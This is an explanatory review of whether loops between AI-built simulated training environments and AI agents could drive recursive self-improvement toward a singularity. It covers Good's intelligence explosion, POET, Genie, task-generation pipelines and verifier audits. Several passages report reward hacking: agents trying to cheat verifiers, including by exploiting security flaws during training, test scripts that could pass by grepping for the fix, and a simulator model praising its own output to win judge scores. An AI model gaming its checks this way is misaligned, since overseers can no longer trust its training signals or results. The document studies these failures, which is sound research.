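# Do feedback loops between simulated training environments and AI capability support claims of recursive self-improvement toward a technological singularity?

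## The loop and the argument built on it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves the methods used to improve AI systems, so that later improvements are easier or larger. Some writers expect this to lead to a technological singularity, a time of change too fast for people to foresee or control. The idea dates to the 1960s and originally concerned machines that design other machines. A newer version concerns simulation. AI agents (systems that act in steps, see the result of each action and pursue a task) increasingly learn by practising in simulated settings, and AI systems increasingly build those settings. If better agents build better simulators, which then train better agents, each could keep improving the other. Whether this loop could lead to a singularity depends on several separate claims, some much better supported than others.

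### Learning by trial and reward

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) shows a small simulated world, a forest with two houses, one with a red door and one with a blue door. An agent sees the scene as a picture, receives the instruction "Open the blue door" and acts by pressing keys, as a person playing a video game would.

Suppose the agent starts with no skill. It presses keys more or less at random, and most attempts end among the trees, but occasionally it opens the blue door by chance. After every attempt, a verifier, the part of the environment that checks for success, returns a reward of 1 if the blue door is open and 0 if it is not. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's neural network to make the key presses of rewarded attempts slightly more probable and those of failed attempts slightly less probable. Over thousands of attempts, the agent learns to walk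 straight to the door. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning, and they call the setting, with its tasks, rules and scoring, a training environment.

Even this toy case shows how much depends on the environment. The agent learns whatever the verifier rewards, so if a poorly designed verifier rewards opening any door, the agent will learn to open the nearest one. It also learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, because every attempt then earns the same reward and the algorithm can't compare successes with failures. Useful tasks are near the limit of what the agent can already do, and that limit rises as the agent improves.

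A simulator is any program that stands in for the real setting during training. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) divides simulators by how they represent the state of the world. A simulator written as code stores the state explicitly. For example, a variable in memory records whether the blue door is open, and the verifier can read it. A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to predict what the agent will see next from what it has seen so far and which key it presses. It has no variable for the door that a program could look up, so a verifier has to judge success from the images.

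Genie 2 is a world model trained on a large collection of videos. It generates a playable 3D world from a single picture, so nobody has to program the forests and doors. But its worlds stayed consistent for a minute at most, and in one of the outtakes that Parker-Holder and colleagues published, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. Still, both kinds of simulator make practice easier to repeat. A computer can reset a virtual kitchen instantly and run a thousand copies at once, whereas in a real kitchen somebody has to put the cups back after every attempt.

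### The intelligence explosion and two meanings of "singularity"

The older argument does not depend on simulators. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought people would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

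In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, an intelligence explosion could follow. The machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Because people designed the first machine, the new one would be more intelligent than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor.

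Chalmers, a philosopher, makes the argument conditional on intelligence being comparable between systems and on each machine doing what it is capable of doing, which a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop. Even then, the argument shows only that each machine is more intelligent than the last, not how much more intelligent it is or how long it takes to build. The gains could keep shrinking, as in the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which rises at every step but never reaches 2.

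Ray Solomonoff and later Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an argument about timing, which Chalmers treats separately as the "speed explosion". Suppose human-level AIs need two years to double the speed of computers, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed, but speed and intelligence might still far exceed human levels before reaching a physical limit.

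That four-year series is a singularity in the mathematical sense, meaning growth that would reach infinity at a finite date. The loose sense requires only technological change too fast to foresee or control. John von Neumann seems to have meant something like the loose sense in a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam recorded in the 1950s, about accelerating progress and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993) popularized the word in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and expected the event between 2005 and 2030. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity at any finite date, so evidence for a singularity in the loose sense is not by itself evidence for one in the mathematical sense.

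### Repeated and recursive improvement

A system can get better many times over without any of this happening. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, give the distinction a simple notation. They call whatever proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to a system the improver. Write X for the thing under improvement, F for the feedback on how it performs and I for the improver. Then each new version is

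Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ, Fₖ)

where k counts the versions. If I stays the same throughout, the improvement is merely repeated. The door-opening agent is a case in point: after ten thousand attempts it opens doors far better, while the algorithm that trains it is exactly what it was at the start. Improvement becomes recursive when I changes as well, and changes for the better, so that later versions gain more than the old improver would have given them.

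Dong and colleagues turn this into a test. A frozen copy of the old improver and the new improver each make the next improvement, and the process counts as recursive only if the new one does better. Liu and colleagues add that both should start from the same system and have the same budget. Most of the work that Dong and colleagues review achieves self-improvement, but few of the systems update their own improver at all. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) finds that some systems improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that existing studies do not establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

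People use the label "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than the test would allow. *The Trinity* (2026), for instance, uses the term in its title and presents a system that generates worlds and improves agents together. The system leaves the underlying model frozen and changes the harness, meaning the code, tools, memory and instructions around a model that turn it into an agent. Such a system could still pass the test, since a better harness could also be better at making further improvements, but the title alone does not show that it does.

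Definitions differ on whether an agent that builds its own simulator counts as improving its improver. Dong and colleagues include task generators, reward code and verifiers in the improvement process, so an agent that writes better tasks for its successor has changed the improver. Liu and colleagues assign tasks and curricula to the environment, so the same agent has changed its surroundings and may have left the improver as it was. The frozen-copy test is the better guide here because it measures what happens to the next gain, wherever the boundary is drawn.

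### From machine design to simulated worlds

Vinge made simulation part of the argument early on. He observed that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, with the world acting as its own simulator. People can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. By this analogy, computers that ran such experiments much faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between people and other animals. The analogy explains why the speed of simulation could matter so much, but it assumes that the simulations are accurate.

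Clune (2019) turned the idea into a research programme in *AI-GAs*. The title stands for "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn how to produce general AI instead of relying on engineers to assemble it piece by piece. Such an algorithm would search for network designs and learning methods and generate its own training environments. Clune thought the environments were the hardest and least studied part. Programs that mastered Go and the video game Dota by playing against themselves always had an opponent of matching strength. But the rules of the game never changed, and no amount of play within them would teach an agent to drive or write poetry, so the environment also has to expand as the agent improves.

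An algorithm called POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Clune helped develop, shows how that can work. It starts with a simulated robot on an easy obstacle course. Once the robot does well enough, the algorithm makes a slightly altered copy of the course, with a wider gap or a taller tree stump. It tries existing robots on the new course and discards the course if it is far too hard for all of them or far too easy for any of them. Otherwise, the robot that does best trains on the new course while training on the old courses continues. Quite often, a robot that learned something better on another course replaces one that has got stuck.

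POET could only produce courses with hills, gaps and stumps. Clune wanted generators that could produce any learning environment, but admitted not knowing what to reward such a generator for. One suggestion was to reward it when agents from earlier environments learn a new one faster than beginners do and still have something to learn from it. Clune described the approach as a bet that general AI could arise entirely inside virtual worlds and, being general, would then learn the real world quickly. This does not resolve the doubt about whether virtual worlds can produce an agent that general. Clune also warned that the approach tries to create a runaway process. In POET itself, however, the loop is incomplete, because the robots influence which courses survive but do not design them.

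Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, come closer to supplying it. They call a system open-ended, from an observer's point of view, when its output is novel and learnable. The output is novel if, however much the observer has learned by a given date, something harder to predict will still come later, and learnable if seeing more of the past always helps the observer predict what comes next. A television showing static is learnable but soon stops being novel, because once the observer knows that the noise is uniform there is nothing left to learn. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary, unrelated channels, it stays novel but stops being learnable.

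Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended, which makes open-endedness necessary but leaves it unclear whether it would be sufficient. Their own examples are limited. AlphaGo kept finding strategies that were new to the best human players, but only within Go. AdA, an agent trained on a pool of 25 billion task variants, showed less and less that was new after about a month, because the tasks were not rich enough and the network was not large enough. Hughes and colleagues think large pretrained models have improved the prospects, because these models have absorbed human notions of what is interesting and can write variations on existing tasks. More advanced models should then generate better tasks, which in theory supplies the second half of the loop, from AI capability back to training environments.

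Two of the same researchers, Clune and Michael Dennis, later worked on Genie 2, which generates virtual worlds. Parker-Holder and colleagues present it as a remedy for the shortage of rich and varied training environments that could give future agents a "limitless curriculum of novel worlds". A year later, Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) described an agent that runs on the company's Gemini model and practises in video games and in worlds from Genie 3, a later version of the generator. Gemini sets a task and estimates a reward for the agent's attempt, which is added to a bank of experience used to train the next version of the agent. Google DeepMind calls this a "virtuous cycle" and reports that the agent learned to do tasks it had previously failed. As described, though, the cycle retrains the agent but not the generator, so improvements to SIMA 2 do not yet improve Genie.

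Other groups have closed the loop on a smaller scale through co-evolution, which is training that changes an agent and its environment in response to each other. WebEvolver pairs a web-browsing agent with a world model that imitates web pages. It retrains both on successful browsing runs, and the updated world model then generates pages for the agent's next round of training. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this let the agent improve past the plateau that agents reach when their world model isn't updated, though such evidence is rare beyond web agents. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026) lists further cases, including an agent in Minecraft and agents that train inside video models.

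So loops of this type exist. Dong and colleagues propose the most ambitious plan for one, which they describe as an early-stage concept. An agent would practise in virtual environments that become steadily more complex and realistic until it could work in the physical world. It would then send back data to make the simulation more faithful.

### Simulation as the bottleneck

In the essay *The Eon of Simulation*, Susung Hong asks what a self-improving system is improving towards, a question that discussions of self-improvement usually skip. A benchmark is a narrow simulation, and a system that gets better at it improves only within what the simulation covers. The ability to rewrite its own code therefore doesn't give a system a direction to improve in. Hong points to biological evolution, which has had self-modifying machinery for billions of years. Light-sensitive cells were useful because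 of the world around them, and nobody had to specify sight as a goal. On this view, the limit on self-improving intelligence has always been the simulation it lived in.

Hong conjectures that two properties of a simulation determine how much self-improvement matters outside it: efficiency, which is how fast the simulation runs and lets solutions emerge, and transferability, which is how well those solutions carry over to the world. Text does well on both. Hong thinks this explains why language models improved so quickly, because predicting words bypasses the slow process of learning through a body and senses, and people have spent millennia writing down what they know. But text contains only what people found worth saying. Video does worse, because the internet has plenty of what people like to watch and far too little of the visual experience that shaped animal eyes. Reality is perfectly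 transferable but very inefficient, because it is slow, irreversible and resource-intensive to query, so an AI that learned directly in the world would go back to learning at the slow rate.

Hong expects "a long, noisy ramp" of many small breakthroughs, each arriving when some narrow simulation becomes efficient or transferable enough to matter. Hong models the ramp on the training of large neural networks, where single abilities can appear suddenly while the average error declines smoothly.

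The essay contains no measurements, and the step from training curves to the course of technology is an analogy. Its two constraints, efficiency and transferability, are still worth keeping because one can improve while the other worsens. A simulator that runs ten times faster by ignoring friction is more efficient but less transferable, and nobody can say in advance whether the trade is a good one. The essay also doesn't address whether agents themselves will raise the efficiency and transferability of the next simulation, which a singularity would depend on. If they do, the ramp could get steeper as it goes.

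### Six premises

In each round of the loop, the agent improves the simulator and then trains in it. The argument that these rounds lead to a singularity needs six premises.

1. More capable agents build better simulators. An agent may write the simulator's code, or it may supply the recordings from which a world model learns. Either way, extra skill in the agent has to show up as extra quality in the simulator.
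2. Better simulators train more capable agents. "Better" has to mean better for learning, which realism alone does not guarantee.
3. What agents learn there holds in the real world. The loss of performance on leaving the simulator, known as the sim-to-real gap, has to stay small. Otherwise the agents become experts in the simulator's mistakes.
4. Gains do not shrink from round to round. If the first round adds 10 points and every later round adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes 20, however long the loop runs.
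5. The gains reach AI research itself. Skill at games or household chores has to become skill at designing, training and testing AI systems, or the loop improves its agents and leaves the rest of AI development as it was.
6. The resulting feedback is strong and fast enough for runaway growth. Liu and colleagues note that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and that diminishing returns, limits on computing power and the rising cost of checking results may all hold growth back.

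None of these writers defends the whole list. Clune argues for premise 2 and bets on premise 3. Hughes and colleagues give a reason to believe premise 1. Good starts at premise 5, with a machine that can already do the research, and asserts premise 6. Hong sees premises 2 and 3 as the hard part and expects no sudden wall of the kind that premise 6 suggests. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all of them are true at about one in four. The premises are not really independent, since whatever keeps gains from shrinking also makes premise 6 more likely, so the figure only illustrates how much the probability can fall when every premise has to hold.

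If the chain breaks, a good deal can survive, depending on where.

| Premises that hold | Premise that fails | What still follows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Stronger agents, as fast as people can build better simulators for them |
| 1, 2 | 3 | A working loop whose skills stay inside its simulated worlds, much as AlphaGo's stayed inside Go |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4 | Agents that are useful in the real world, from a loop that levels off |
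| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | A one-time boost to AI research |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | Lasting gains in some field, household robots for example, while AI research keeps its old pace |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | Faster AI research, perhaps much faster, with no runaway: a ramp like Hong's |

The failure of any of the first four premises would also not refute Good's argument, because AI systems might become good at AI research through training on text or in hand-built environments, and an intelligence explosion could then start. Showing that the simulator loop levels off would rule out one route to a singularity but provide little evidence about the others.

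Premise 3 is also much easier to satisfy for some kinds of work than for others. A robot that practises in a virtual kitchen must later handle real objects and real friction. A coding agent that practises on a copy of a real software project is already working in conditions very close to those it will face in use, and a large part of AI research consists of writing and running code. The six premises may therefore be easiest to satisfy with simulated research tasks, rather than with robots or virtual forests. Even there, a practice task that finishes in an hour is a poor substitute for a training run that takes months, and a simulator that predicts the result of the longer run has to predict it accurately.

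## Do more capable agents build better simulators?

An AI system can write a simulator as code or act as the simulator itself by serving as a world model, and the two require different abilities. To simulate an airline's customer service desk, the code would need a database of bookings and a function that cancels one. A world model would only predict the reply to a cancellation, without any actual booking records. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers have good ways of checking whether an environment is correct, but few ways of measuring how diverse, complex or faithful it is. Comparisons between simulator builders therefore tend to show whether an environment works, but much less about whether it is useful for training.

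### Writing environments as code

In *Agent-World* (2026), researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance describe a pipeline that turns a theme into a set of tasks. The themes come from published tool specifications, datasets of tool use and product documents from particular industries. For each theme, an agent searches the web for real data, stores it as a database and enlarges it over several rounds. A coding agent then writes the tools a learner will use to read and change the database, along with tests for each tool. The pipeline keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests. It produced 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools.

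The pipeline creates many of the tasks by working backwards from a sequence of tool calls to a question. It first links tools that depend on each other. Looking up an order, for example, requires the order number that another tool returned when it created the order. A random walk along these links gives a plausible sequence of calls. The pipeline runs the sequence and records the result, and a language model then writes a question that the sequence answers, without naming the tools. For tasks with loops and conditions, the model writes the question first, then a program that solves it and a second program that checks answers. Finally, an agent attempts each task five times, and the pipeline keeps those the agent solves at least twice.

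These filters are lenient. A tool can pass despite failing four tests in ten, and an agent can reach the expected answer twice even if that answer is wrong. The builder is always GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that scores only 4.7% on MCP-Mark, a benchmark of similar tool use. A model can evidently build practice tasks for work that it does badly itself. But the agents being trained are two smaller Qwen models, so the training does not change the builder.

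*SimWorld Studio* (2026) allows a more direct test of premise 1, because its coding agent, SimCoder, can run on different models. SimCoder builds 3D worlds in the Unreal game engine. When a user asks for a maze, it calls tools that place walls and containers, and two verifiers check the result. One runs fixed checks, such as counting collisions. The other is a vision-language model that scores screenshots against the request. In one example, the first verifier found five collisions, and the second gave the maze 1 out of 5 because it had no clear path. SimCoder removed the surplus containers and saved the procedure as a reusable skill. It then chose a start and a goal on the walkable ground and exported the maze as a training environment.

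The researchers changed only the model and kept the same tools and verifiers. On a scale from 0 to 1, scenes built from a text prompt scored 0.36 with Qwen3.5-9B, 0.59 with the larger Qwen3.5-27B, 0.70 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.77 with Claude Opus 4.6. The models ranked in the same order for scenes built from images and for edits to existing scenes, though Opus beat Sonnet by only 0.01 on the edits. This is good evidence for premise 1, but it is based on nine scenes and partly on a model's judgement.

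Tools that people designed for working with the engine also made a large difference. The coding agent scored 0.16 without them and 0.45 with them, a bigger jump than any step from one model to the next. The checking loop added 0.10, and letting SimCoder accumulate its own tools and skills added another 0.21. That last gain came without any change to the underlying model, so a builder can improve through practice as well as through greater general ability.

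*SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with a less clear result. It turns pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project, into training environments. The building agent can switch the project between its versions before and after a human programmer's fix, and must write a test script that fails on the first and passes on the second. A script could easily cheat by searching the source code for the text of the fix without running anything, so a language model inspects every script and rejects those that do this.

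Claude Opus 4.5 built a valid environment for 77.81% of 320 pull requests, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 69.69%. A small Qwen model trained for the job reached 78.44%. Its lead over Opus is only two pull requests and means little, but it beat Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger general coding model, by almost 30 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed 66.88%, less than the older Sonnet 4's 75.62%. Sonnet 4.5 was better with Python but much worse with C and C++, where it succeeded on 12 of 40 pull requests, compared with 27 for Sonnet 4.

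All of these models are at least about a year old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do. But their ranking is still evidence that skill at building environments doesn't simply follow from being a better coding agent, since a small specialist matched the strongest general model and a new version did worse than the old one.

### Models that build their own training tasks

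The simulator loop requires the model being trained to build the simulators itself, or at least to pass its gains on to the model that does. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved in this direction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a task as consisting of a problem, an environment and a verification system. DeepSeek rewards the model for constructing difficult tasks without critical flaws, and repeats the training so that the model constructs better ones.

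DeepSeek uses several agents to build its coding tasks. One decides whether a software project can run in isolation and designs a task around it. Another sets up the environment and writes the tests. Several more attempt the task, an inspector looks for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes what the inspector finds. DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in this stage of training to better data and environments. It also calls the model's ability to construct its own tasks "far from perfect". It gives no figures for how much the tasks improved as the model did, which would be the most direct test of premise 1.

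Other developers combine methods. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) uses its own model to build coding environments from GitHub projects, runs agents on them repeatedly to estimate difficulty, and adds constraints to tasks that prove too easy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture of synthetic tasks and tasks from outside vendors. Beam's developers gave an agent a list of known ways to cheat, told it to try them on the verifiers, and discarded every task where it succeeded.

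An experiment in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) suggests that a model can set tasks harder than those it can solve. Without this ability, the loop would stop early. The researchers sampled 50 synthetic tasks and gave them to the model that had helped to create them, which solved 12%. The best closed model, GPT-5-Thinking, solved 62%. A model can create such tasks by working backwards. If it starts from a chain of ten tool calls, it already has the answer, while the solver has to discover the chain.

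A low success rate can also mean that the task is broken. The technical report *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns about tasks that agents fail in all four attempts. The leading cause of false zero scores was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the verifier, which lets the reference pass and makes every correct answer fail. In the DeepSeek experiment, GPT-5-Thinking's successes are evidence that many of the tasks were sound, but the ones it failed could have been hard, broken or both.

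Tasks can also look harder than they are. According to *AutoGym* (2026), tasks that a language model writes in a single pass often have convoluted wording, but models of similar ability still solve them. More careful generation helps and is cheap. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) reports generating 105 acceptable terminal tasks for about $1.08 each. The study measures depth by counting turns, and its tasks had a median of 45, compared with 5 to 9 for existing synthetic datasets.

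### How often tasks and verifiers are broken

Newly generated environments contain many defects. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that manual inspection of 80 unrepaired synthetic web environments found 1,286 defects, or about 16 in each. They included faulty page structures, inconsistent data and impossible tasks. Using one language model as the checker left about 30% of tasks infeasible and led to needless edits to sound parts. A group of more specialized checkers did substantially better on the same budget.

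Checking by AI also has limits at larger scales. Chen and colleagues produced 807,693 software environments and acknowledge that some have ambiguous instructions or tests that don't match the task. They built an agent to judge the quality of each environment, but it agreed with human labels only 78.72% of the time.

People also make mistakes when they build and check tasks. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a well-known coding benchmark, are broken, and an audit that found 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks, about one in six, open to cheating. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Veritas* that 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from an earlier benchmark, SWE-bench, and flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The final selection of 500 tasks still included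 26 whose tests accepted wrong answers. An AI builder that makes mistakes may therefore be no worse than a human one, but a feedback loop can repeat the AI's mistakes over many rounds.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well AI systems write verifiers. An agent received a task and wrote a verifier without seeing any solution. The researchers then ran the verifier on attempts whose correctness they had established, and compared its verdicts with the official ones. Their main measure is based on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

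κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of verdicts that match and pₑ is the share that would match by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the attempts are correct and the verifier passes half of them, a score of 0.8 means that 90% of verdicts match.

With the same model, GLM-5.2, seven ordinary harnesses scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on a set of customer service tasks, while Veritas, a harness designed for writing verifiers, scored 0.79. Veritas gives the agent an exact description of the evidence the verifier will receive, a library of professional rules, and principles for writing fair checks. On terminal tasks, where the environments are more complicated, Veritas scored only 0.47. Adding its three components to Claude Code raised that harness from 0.24 to 0.59 on the same tasks. Much of an agent's skill at building environments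 therefore lies in its harness, which the agent could in principle rewrite to improve that skill. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this in which a model or a researcher proposed one edit per round, and they kept four of the 32 edits.

When the ordinary harnesses produced a verifier at all, it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. This is less harmful to training than accepting wrong ones, because it wastes a task instead of teaching the agent a wrong answer. Accepting wrong answers becomes a bigger problem as agents improve, because they also get better at finding loopholes. DeepSeek reports that its agents frequently tried to cheat during training, sometimes by exploiting recently disclosed security flaws in the surrounding software. A verifier good enough for one generation of agents may not be good enough for the next, so the builder has to improve just to keep the quality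 of its environments constant.

### Predicting how an environment responds

The second way to make a simulator is to have a language model predict what an environment would return after each action, instead of writing code to compute it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, presents models that do this for seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, the command line, software engineering, Android phones, web browsing and desktop computers. For example, if an agent runs a Python script that needs too much memory, the model has to predict the error message, including the line where the script fails.

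The team also built AgentWorldBench to measure how accurate such predictions are. Agents running on strong models carried out tasks from nine existing benchmarks in real environments, and the team recorded every output from those environments. The model being tested receives the history up to some point and the agent's next action, and predicts the output. The benchmark contains 2,170 such predictions. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and scores it from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria: format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The final score is the average, rescaled to 0–100.

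A simulator can't reproduce every detail of the original, so the judge applies different standards to different content. If the agent prints a file that it wrote earlier, the prediction must match the file exactly. If the agent asks which version of a program came with the computer, any plausible version will do. A process number only has to be in a valid range. Three different judges gave different absolute scores but ranked the models in nearly the same order.

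The table gives the overall score, which is the average over all seven kinds of environment, and the scores for three of them.

| Model | Overall | Tool calls | Web search | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 58.71 | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.25 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.80 | 69.90 | 29.30 | 57.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.59 | 54.93 | 35.14 | 59.18 |
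| Qwen-AgentWorld-35B | 56.39 | 64.79 | 36.69 | 53.96 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (base of the 397B model) | 54.74 | 68.31 | 30.81 | 55.30 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (base of the 35B model) | 47.73 | 57.87 | 25.98 | 46.13 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.88 | 42.96 | 18.78 | 43.81 |

Some of these results fit premise 1. The large Qwen3.5 model predicts better than the small one, and Opus 4.6 outperforms the smaller Sonnet 4.6, which scores 56.04. But newer models are not consistently better. Opus 4.8 scores lower than Opus 4.6, and Qwen3.6-35B scores almost five points lower than Qwen3.5-35B.

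Tool calls account for the whole decline from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, which weakens the comparison as evidence. Opus 4.8 averages 56.9 on the other six kinds of environment, and Opus 4.6 averages 55.8. The 15-point drop on tool calls could reflect a change in how the newer model formats or abbreviates its answers, rather than a poorer understanding of the tools. But Qwen3.6-35B is worse than its predecessor on all seven kinds of environment.

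The effect of training is clearer. Training the 35B model to simulate raised its score by 8.66 points, more than the 7.01-point gap between the two base models, although the larger has about eleven times as many parameters. Simulating is thus partly a separate skill, which developers can train directly and which does not automatically improve as a model becomes a better agent. The Qwen team cites a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any agent able to generalize across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. That is compatible with this result, because a model can use such knowledge to choose actions without being able to write out, line by line, what a terminal will display.

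Web search is the hardest environment to simulate, with a best score of only 37.82. A model can learn the rules a terminal follows and work out most outputs from the commands. But search results depend on what is on the web that day, and a model cannot infer the contents of a page it has never seen, so greater capability helps less. For training, it is more practical to invent a consistent fictional web, which the Qwen team also does, because the simulator then has no real facts to get wrong.

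### Training agents to simulate

A defender of the loop can reply that even if simulating is a separate skill, developers can train agents in it, just as they train them in coding. The Qwen team's results support this reply. Their model learns first from records of agents interacting with environments, then from worked examples of reasoning about what will happen next, and finally through reinforcement learning that rewards accurate predictions. In one experiment, the team applied the last stage to the command line alone. The model's score there rose from 32.8 to 47.0, but its scores also rose from 52.0 to 63.5 on software engineering and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search. So the model learned something general about how environments respond, which means that learning to simulate takes less training than learning seven separate skills would.

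There are two reasons to discount the gains somewhat. First, the reward in the last stage uses the same five criteria as the benchmark, so the model may have learned partly what such judges score highly. During training it began inserting praise of its own output into its predictions, until the team changed the scoring to discourage this. Separate checks with fixed rules did support the main findings. Second, training added only 3.97 points to the 397B model, less than half of what it added to the small one. The larger model may already have had much of the ability that the training teaches. If so, general ability and training are partly substitutes, and the gain from training will keep shrinking as models improve.

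The reply also weakens premise 1, which now claims only that better agents can build better simulators after additional training, not that they do so automatically. That training needs data from real environments. The Qwen team used more than 10 million records of interaction with such environments, some from its own agents. More capable agents can supply records of longer and more complicated tasks, but the records still have to come from real terminals, phones and websites, so this part of the loop is limited by the speed of those systems.

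### What people still do

People have largely stopped writing such environments one at a time, but they still supply much of the material. Chen and colleagues build theirs from changes that programmers made to real projects, which provide a problem, a solution and tests. They started with 33.3 million pull requests from five years of GitHub's history. About one million passed their filters, and most of those are now environments. Further growth from this source would depend on looser filters or on how fast programmers produce new changes. The IQuest team partly avoids this limit by reusing environments that already work, for instance by introducing new faults for an agent to repair.

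DeepSeek relies on employees and outside partners for records of real work and examples of failure. At Qwen, an AI system drafted and tested the instructions that tell the model how to simulate, and human reviewers approved them. SimCoder needs its human-made tools, and Veritas draws on 19,603 rules, most of them for assessing work in finance and law. AI systems could take over many of these jobs, but people also supply information about what they want and how their workplaces operate, which an agent can't obtain just by becoming more capable.

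Building environments for open research problems is harder still. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes this as the labour-intensive part of the work, and reports that constructing a faithful environment with a trustworthy verifier was at least as difficult as the task the agent would face inside it. A weak model can set hard database tasks by working backwards from a known answer, but that method doesn't help when nobody knows the answer. A research environment can still reward measurable progress, such as a program that runs faster. Where success is harder to measure, an agent may need to be good at research before it can build a good environment for practising it.

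## Do better simulators train more capable agents?

To test premise 2, researchers need to train copies of one agent in different simulators, keep everything else the same, and test the copies outside those simulators. Comparing an agent before and after training is easier, but it shows only that practice in a simulator helps, not that a better simulator helps more. Both designs cover a single round of the feedback loop.

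### The same agent in different simulators

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a comparison of this kind for agents that do office work on a computer. The tasks imitate those of OpenClaw, an open-source agent used for scheduling, email and file management. The researchers took a few records of real sessions and reduced each to a user's request and a starting state, such as the installed applications and the files in a folder. They varied both to produce 4,000 practice tasks, each with a list of conditions for success. During training, a language model simulated the computer's response to every action, for up to 50 turns per task.

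The agent was Qwen3.5-35B. One copy trained with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model, as its simulator. Another trained with the team's own 397B world model.

| Simulator used in training | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld-397B | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent clearly improved after practicing with the dedicated world model but barely improved with the general model, which also scored about eight points lower on simulation accuracy in AgentWorldBench. This directly supports premise 2, but we can't tell from two simulators whether the benefit keeps growing with accuracy or appears only above some threshold. Very small differences in these scores also mean little, since on another benchmark in the paper the same starting model scores 34.02 in one experiment and 33.38 in another.

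Robotics provides more comparisons of this type. The simulator is usually a video world model, which takes a camera image and a planned arm movement and generates a video of what happens next. These videos can look convincing but still get the part that matters wrong, for instance by showing an object snap into the gripper before the gripper touches it. The contact takes up only a few pixels, so training a model to match pixels penalizes this error only slightly.

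Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *GroundedDream* with a second network, called a critic. The critic compares how scenes develop over several seconds in the world model's videos and in recordings of the same actions from the same starting point. The world model then trains to reduce the difference. After this training, rankings based on the generated videos placed a successful sequence of actions above a failed one about 85% of the time, up from 71%.

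The researchers then trained the same robot agent in the uncorrected and corrected versions of the world model, with the same verifier and number of training steps. On four real tasks, including stacking cups and inserting a test tube, the agent's success rate rose by an average of 20 percentage points with the corrected version and 8 with the uncorrected one. The agent also trained for LIBERO, a simulated robotics benchmark, where its success rate rose from 53.3% to 90.0%, close to what it achieved by practising directly in LIBERO. It had a lot of room to improve because it had started with one demonstration per task.

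Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Case of Mistaken Identity*, found a fault in a world model called Prophet, which moves the arm as instructed but may show the object ending up where a different action would have put it. Prophet's scores for several possible actions had almost no correlation with the results in a conventional simulator (0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The researchers repaired the model by training it on sets of five different actions from the same starting state, together with the true result of each. The repair left a standard measure of video realism almost unchanged.

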